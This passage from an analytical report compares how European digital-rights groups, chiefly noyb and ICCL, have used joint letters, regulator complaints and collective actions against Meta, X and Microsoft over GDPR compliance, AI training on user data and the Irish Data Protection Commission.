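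None of this, including the AI clause, had become law by 26 November. The Parliament must agree on its own position before trilogues can start, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy by October.

### Who signed, and what a signature means

EDRi took part in all seven of the joint texts listed here. Panoptykon was involved in six, ICCL in four and noyb in two.

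| Joint text | EDRi | ICCL | noyb | Panoptykon | People vs Big Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act statement, November 2021 | Drafted | Signed | No | Drafted | No |
| AI Act statement, July 2023 | Drafted | Drafted | No | Drafted | No |
| Against delaying the AI Act, July 2025 | Signed | No | No | Signed | No |
| Three-group letter, 10 November 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | No | No |
| Letter of 133 groups, November 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
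| On the AI proposal, April 2026 | Signed | No | No | Signed | No |
| On the data proposal, June 2026 | Signed | No | No | Signed | Signed |

ICCL's absence from the 2026 letters does not show that it had changed its mind or left the coalition. noyb did not sign the June letter about the GDPR either, though it clearly cared about the issue. It published the leaked Irish draft and, for its *Ranking*, went through the amendments to identify which members of the Parliament wanted to weaken privacy. A group may not sign a letter because it missed the deadline, dislikes a paragraph or prefers to write its own. However, EDRi's signature does not count as ICCL's, because affiliates have no vote on EDRi's positions.

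A signature is also weak evidence of commitment. Joining 132 other organisations takes only an email and someone's approval, and few readers will ask any one signatory to defend a particular sentence. The three-group letter is better evidence because, with so few signatories, each had to be ready to defend the legal argument. Drafting the 2023 statement also took real work, though outsiders can't tell how the 13 organisations divided it. Campaigning takes the most work, since it means following a proposal through successive drafts for a year or more. noyb and EDRi have plainly done this on the Omnibus. ICCL's two signatures from November 2025 establish its position, but they are not enough to show that it has done the same.

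### Recommender systems

Unlike ICCL's other collaborations, its work with People vs Big Tech mainly produced research. It is unclear whether ICCL formally belongs to the network or signed its manifesto, the People's Declaration, though membership may not mean much in such an informal network. ICCL and People vs Big Tech signed the November 2025 letter separately.

The strongest link between the groups is *Fixing Recommender Systems*, a 2023 briefing from People vs Big Tech. On 25 August that year, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to nineteen of the largest platforms and search engines. They had to assess the risks their services create, reduce them, and submit to independent audits. The first assessments were about to reach the European Commission, and the briefing was meant to help its officials judge whether the platforms had examined the right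 sources of risk.

Katarzyna Szymielewicz and Dorota Głowacka, both of Panoptykon, wrote the paper, but Szymielewicz did so as a senior adviser to ICCL. They describe six mechanisms by which recommender systems can cause harm and set out what platforms should disclose about them. They admit that causation is hard to prove.

This difficulty is a good argument for disclosure. Suppose teenagers who watch many dieting videos also feel worse about their bodies. The recommender system may have made them unhappy, or unhappy teenagers may have looked for the videos. A platform can investigate by showing two versions of its feed to similar groups of users and comparing the results. Outside researchers can rarely do this, so they need the platform's test results and a description of what its system is designed to maximise.

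Two organisations and a network produced the briefing together, and two people from Panoptykon wrote it. One of them, Szymielewicz, also advised ICCL, which makes it difficult to separate ICCL's contribution from Panoptykon's. The arrangement gave ICCL expertise that its own small team might not have had, and it gave Panoptykon a way to promote its ideas in Ireland, where most of the big platforms have their European headquarters.

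ICCL then took up the issue with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. In December 2023 the regulator consulted on an online safety code for video platforms. One measure under discussion would have switched off recommender systems based on profiling unless the user chose to turn them on. ICCL campaigned for this measure, which would have mattered well beyond Ireland because the code applies to platforms with their European base there. The regulator left the measure out of the final code in October 2024.

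## ICCL and noyb on AI training: shared aims, different tactics

In their joint letter on the Digital Omnibus, ICCL and noyb both opposed giving AI companies an easy legal ground for training on people's data. Otherwise, they have mostly used different tactics. noyb has challenged particular companies' training plans and tried to stop them. ICCL has asked whether a company like Meta can control the data it already holds, and whether the DPC is fit to make it do so.

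### noyb's case against Meta

In 2024 Meta told European users that a new privacy policy would take effect on 26 June, allowing it to use their Facebook and Instagram data to develop "artificial intelligence technology". Meta relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis, so users who didn't want their data used had to object. The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data* reports that noyb responded on 6 June with complaints in 11 countries.

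In its complaint to the DPC, noyb (2024) argued that Meta's commercial interest did not outweigh its users' rights. It also argued that "artificial intelligence technology" was not a specific purpose, since the phrase could cover anything from a photo filter to a credit score. According to noyb, Meta had made objecting needlessly difficult and could not remove anyone's data after using it to train a model.

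That last point was why noyb wanted urgent action. Article 66 of the GDPR lets an authority other than the lead one impose temporary measures in its own country for up to three months if people need immediate protection. noyb argued that a short pause would do Meta little harm, while a late decision might not help users at all.

Meta postponed the training that same month. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) attributes the pause to concerns the DPC itself had raised, and does not mention noyb. But Meta had announced in May that it had already dealt with the DPC's enquiries, according to a statement noyb quoted in its complaint. The pause came within a few weeks of that announcement, and the 11 complaints asking for emergency measures probably contributed to it.

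The formal procedure achieved much less. noyb's *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* records that the Austrian authority refused on 9 August to start an urgent procedure, saying that individuals had no right to demand one and that Meta had already stopped. Three weeks later, the authority forwarded the complaint to the DPC, the regulator noyb had been trying to bypass.

### The Board's opinion and Meta's second attempt

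In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI models. The Board's opinion, issued in December, set out general criteria for regulators and did not rule on Meta's plans. The Board accepted that legitimate interest could be a lawful ground for training if the company passed the usual test. This was a setback for anyone hoping for a general rule that training requires consent, but Meta still had to justify its plans.

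Meta then revised its plans and announced that training would begin on 27 May 2025. The DPC made recommendations after hearing from other European regulators. Meta gave users more notice, simplified the objection form and added measures to filter training data and the models' output. It also updated its assessments of legitimate interest and of whether training was compatible with the purposes for which it had collected the data. The plan excluded private posts, and users could exclude their public posts by making them private.

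These changes improve on the 2024 plan, but none of them requires Meta to ask for consent. The DPC also did not declare the training lawful in its statement. It required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked, and promised to keep monitoring.

On 14 May, before the DPC published that statement, noyb sent Meta a cease and desist letter, a formal demand that often precedes a lawsuit. Max Schrems mainly argued that Meta could simply ask people for permission. noyb estimated that if 10% of Meta's roughly 400 million European users agreed, their data would be enough for a model to learn European languages. Schrems added that OpenAI and Mistral had built better models than Meta's without access to social media data.

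The 10% figure matters because of the necessity test. If posts from 40 million volunteers are enough to train its AI, Meta does not need everyone else's, and its claim to a legitimate interest fails without any weighing of profits against privacy. But noyb's announcement includes no technical evidence for the figure. Volunteers may differ from people who refuse, and 10% is a much smaller sample in some languages than in others. In a country with 500,000 users, 10% would be only 50,000 people, many of whom rarely post.

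Consent is also difficult because posts often include information about other people. If a man lets Meta use his public photographs, his permission does not obviously cover the sister who appears in them. An opt-in system would still be fairer than an opt-out to the people who post, but it would not settle whether their consent covers anyone else.

noyb also warned Meta about the cost of losing. A court could order it to delete a model trained on unlawfully used data, and users could later claim damages. At €500 each, 400 million users would be owed €200 billion. That is a theoretical maximum, because it assumes that every user would qualify for compensation.

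Meta told Brussels Signal (2025) that noyb's arguments were "wrong on the facts and the law". It said it had told users by email and in its apps that they could object at any time, and accused noyb of belonging to "a vocal minority of activist groups" trying to delay AI in Europe. noyb replied that Meta honoured objections only if people made them before the training started. The notices also do little for people who have not opened Facebook for years but whose old posts are still public.

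### The Cologne ruling and what noyb did next

Within days, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne considered Meta's legal ground in a case brought by another organisation, the North Rhine-Westphalia consumer group Verbraucherzentrale NRW. On 23 May 2025, the court refused the group's application for a temporary injunction. Hamburg's data protection commissioner remained critical of Meta's plans, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

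According to Freshfields, the court ruled for Meta, finding that it passed all three parts of the legitimate interest test. The court considered broad, representative EU data essential for AI systems to suit European languages and cultures, which contradicts noyb's view that a minority of willing users would be enough. Although the ruling came in urgent proceedings and does not bind courts in Austria or Ireland, it is the nearest thing to a test of Schrems's consent argument.

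noyb has not yet brought the lawsuit it threatened. In November 2026, noyb's register of collective actions still listed an injunction against Meta's AI training as "planned", with no court or filing date. Its only filed action was against the credit agency CRIF, in Vienna, on 9 June 2026. noyb may have been deterred by Cologne, but it also had other work. It says that the Digital Omnibus took up a lot of its resources, and that package now includes a clause that could weaken the case against Meta before a court hears it.

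### Grok

noyb brought a similar challenge against X, which had begun using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok, without asking them. In August 2024 noyb complained to authorities in nine countries. By then the DPC had already taken X to the Irish High Court, and X had agreed to suspend its use of data collected from EU users between May and August. In September X made that commitment permanent and the court case ended. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

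noyb objected that the court case had not dealt with the central question of whether X needed consent. That was true. Still, the DPC had obtained a binding commitment within weeks, which is hard to square with the idea that campaigners can stop a company quickly only by going around it.

### ICCL and Meta's "data free-for-all"

ICCL's main argument about Meta's data predates the dispute over AI training. In November 2022 Johnny Ryan wrote to Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's head of competition policy, about documents a California court had unsealed. ICCL's *Meta’s internal use of data and the DMA* (2022) does not mention AI, but it raises the problem of knowing where user data is and what it may be used for, which any company training on old user data has to solve.

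A court-appointed official ordered Meta to describe what 149 internal data systems were for and which parts of the business used them. Meta's lawyers replied with a 36-page table, answering for every system that the company had "not previously compiled" the information. When the official asked for a diagram showing where data was stored, a Meta engineer replied, "Effectively the code is its own design document often." Another engineer said that a team responsible for a system might not know all the ways other teams used it.

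Ryan argued that this broke the purpose limitation rule. If Meta could not list its purposes, it could not check whether a new use was compatible with the original, and nobody could give informed consent to it. He also argued that Meta could not comply with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine data from different services.

The evidence is striking, but it comes from a lawsuit in which Meta had reasons to resist handing over information. Meta's failure to compile a list does not prove that it could not make one. Meta said it had "extensive data controls" and one of the most comprehensive privacy programmes of its kind, as RTÉ reported in *Civil liberties council accuses Meta of misusing data*. ICCL had a good answer. Because the GDPR requires companies to document their processing, Ryan urged the Commission to obtain Meta's documentation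 and, if it was inadequate, to press the DPC for a rapid draft decision.

He also wanted the Commission to prepare for "structural remedies", which ICCL (2022) said might mean splitting up Meta, if the company kept violating the DMA. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their data for advertising. That was closer to noyb's argument about consent than to ICCL's about internal control.

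ICCL has also asked for checks before the event when public bodies use AI, through the 2023 statement on the AI Act.

### Pressing the regulator

ICCL also responds to Meta by pressing for a stronger DPC. In September 2022 it wrote to the chair of the Irish parliament's justice committee to correct what it considered mistaken claims about the DPC's legal constraints. In *Application of the GDPR and meeting with LIBE Committee* (2022), ICCL argued that Irish legislation did not unduly burden the regulator. If ICCL is right, the DPC could speed up without a new law.

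In autumn 2025 the government appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former lobbyist for Facebook and WhatsApp, as the DPC's third commissioner. ICCL complained to the European Commission in late October. According to Law Society Gazette's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025), ICCL said that Ireland had failed to protect the regulator's independence and that the selection panel had included no technical experts. ICCL relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the GDPR's rules on independent authorities, among other provisions.

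The Irish Department of Justice said it was fully satisfied with the process. The Commission said it had no power to intervene in such appointments. Ryan replied that it had acted against Belgium over the same kind of conduct and against Poland over the independence of its judges (RTÉ's *European Commission has 'no powers' to intervene in Sweeney appointment*). He had a point, because although the Commission cannot choose an Irish commissioner, it can take a member state to court for breaking EU law. ICCL would still have to show that the process was unlawful, and a commissioner's past employment is not enough to prove that.

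ICCL then damaged its own case by announcing that the Commission had asked the government for more information about the appointment. ICCL had misread a letter of 19 November about another of its complaints. RTÉ's *ICCL accepts error over letter from European Commission* says that complaint was understood to be about the EU directive on collective actions.

### How far the contrast holds

noyb's argument about consent and ICCL's argument about internal control overlap. In its June 2024 complaint, noyb included a purpose limitation claim and argued that Meta could not properly separate sensitive data from other data, or people whose data it could lawfully use from people whose data it could not. Ryan had told the Commission nearly the same thing 19 months earlier. Consent also depends on control, because a company has to be able to find the data of everyone who refuses. But a company with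 perfect records would still need a legal ground for training, so ICCL's argument cannot replace noyb's.

The contrast between avoiding the DPC and reforming it is weaker still. Schrems sued the Irish regulator in 2013, before he founded noyb, when it declined to investigate Facebook's data transfers. noyb later campaigned against an Irish proposal, Section 26A, that it said would legitimise the DPC's habit of declaring documents confidential (noyb, 2023). ICCL has also acted outside Ireland, suing in Hamburg, and Ryan coordinated the complainants in Belgium.

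noyb has arguably done more to change the DPC's conduct, too. In January 2025 the EU's General Court held that the DPC must investigate a part of a 2018 noyb complaint against Meta that it had left out, concerning sensitive data. The Board had told the DPC to investigate, and the DPC had sued the Board, as noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!* explains. The judgment limits how narrowly the DPC can define an inquiry if other authorities object, whereas Ryan lost his own court challenge over the scope of the Google inquiry.

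noyb has a better record on speed than ICCL, though a modest one. Its complaints probably helped to delay Meta's AI training by eleven months, and Meta returned with better safeguards. ICCL's letters and complaints have produced no comparable result, and its attempt to change how the regulator works was always likely to take longer. But noyb succeeded by applying pressure at the right moment. When Meta was ready to proceed and the DPC did not stop it, noyb had no quick way to stop it either.

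### The same legal power, used differently

Both groups can now sue in Ireland without waiting for a regulator, and they can also sue in other EU countries. Under a 2023 Irish law, the government approved ICCL as a qualified entity on 5 June 2024 and noyb on 11 October 2024 (Mondaq, 2026). The Irish register listed five such organisations by June 2026 (Mondaq, 2026).

On 26 May 2025 the High Court gave ICCL permission to sue Microsoft over real-time bidding, in the first collective action under the Irish law. The case concerns Xandr, Microsoft's advertising platform. ICCL wants Microsoft to stop the processing or change it to comply with the GDPR (The Irish Times, 2025), and is asking for an injunction, not damages (Arthur Cox, 2025). Microsoft said it would respond through the appropriate legal channels.

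Ryan said the court's permission had a significance "beyond just Microsoft", because many other large technology firms are based in Ireland (Irish Legal News' *First hurdle cleared in Irish class action lawsuit against Microsoft*). This is the strongest argument for ICCL's approach, since a successful action would give campaigners a way to enforce the GDPR against most of the large platforms even if the DPC got no faster. The approach also bypasses the regulator, a tactic thought of as noyb's.

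The action has also been slow. A trial of preliminary issues was due to start on 16 June 2026, more than a year after the court gave permission, and ICCL does not yet have a judgment on whether Xandr's auctions are lawful. Meanwhile, an ordinary complaint that noyb filed in 2020 led Norway's data protection authority to fine Xandr €8.5 million in October 2026 over personal data from the dating app Grindr.

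Money may explain some of the difference in how the groups use their power. Under a 1634 statute, Ireland forbids outsiders to fund a lawsuit in which they have no legitimate interest. No other EU country has such a restriction. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ireland has had one Big Tech class action in five years*, attributes the shortage of Irish actions to this ban, since non-profits can rarely afford to sue a technology giant alone. Ireland's Law Reform Commission has been considering whether to recommend changing it. noyb can avoid the ban by suing in Austria, as it did with CRIF, but its register does not specify whether it would sue Meta there or in Ireland.

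noyb now calls collective actions its main new approach to enforcement, but it has not given up on complaints. In October 2026 it filed five against Scale AI, over the tracking of people who work on the company's training platform (noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*). Those cases concern workers' privacy and do not test whether a company may train AI on its users' posts.

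### What would favour either approach

The best result for noyb would be a court order stopping Meta from training on Europeans' posts without consent, especially if it came from the EU's Court of Justice and required Meta to delete existing models. To get one, noyb would have to file the action it has been planning since 2025, preferably before the Omnibus changes the law. If the Court of Justice agreed with the judges in Cologne, Schrems's consent argument would be of little use for stopping AI training under the present GDPR, although noyb could still challenge weak safeguards or the use of sensitive data.

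For ICCL, the best result would be an order that forces Microsoft to change its auctions and that other groups can cite against Google or Meta. A Commission case against Ireland over the DPC's independence would also vindicate ICCL's approach if the DPC then decided cases faster or more strictly. If the Microsoft action fails because the Irish procedure is too narrow or too expensive, that would also hurt noyb, which holds the same Irish licence and wants to sue companies that are mostly in Dublin.
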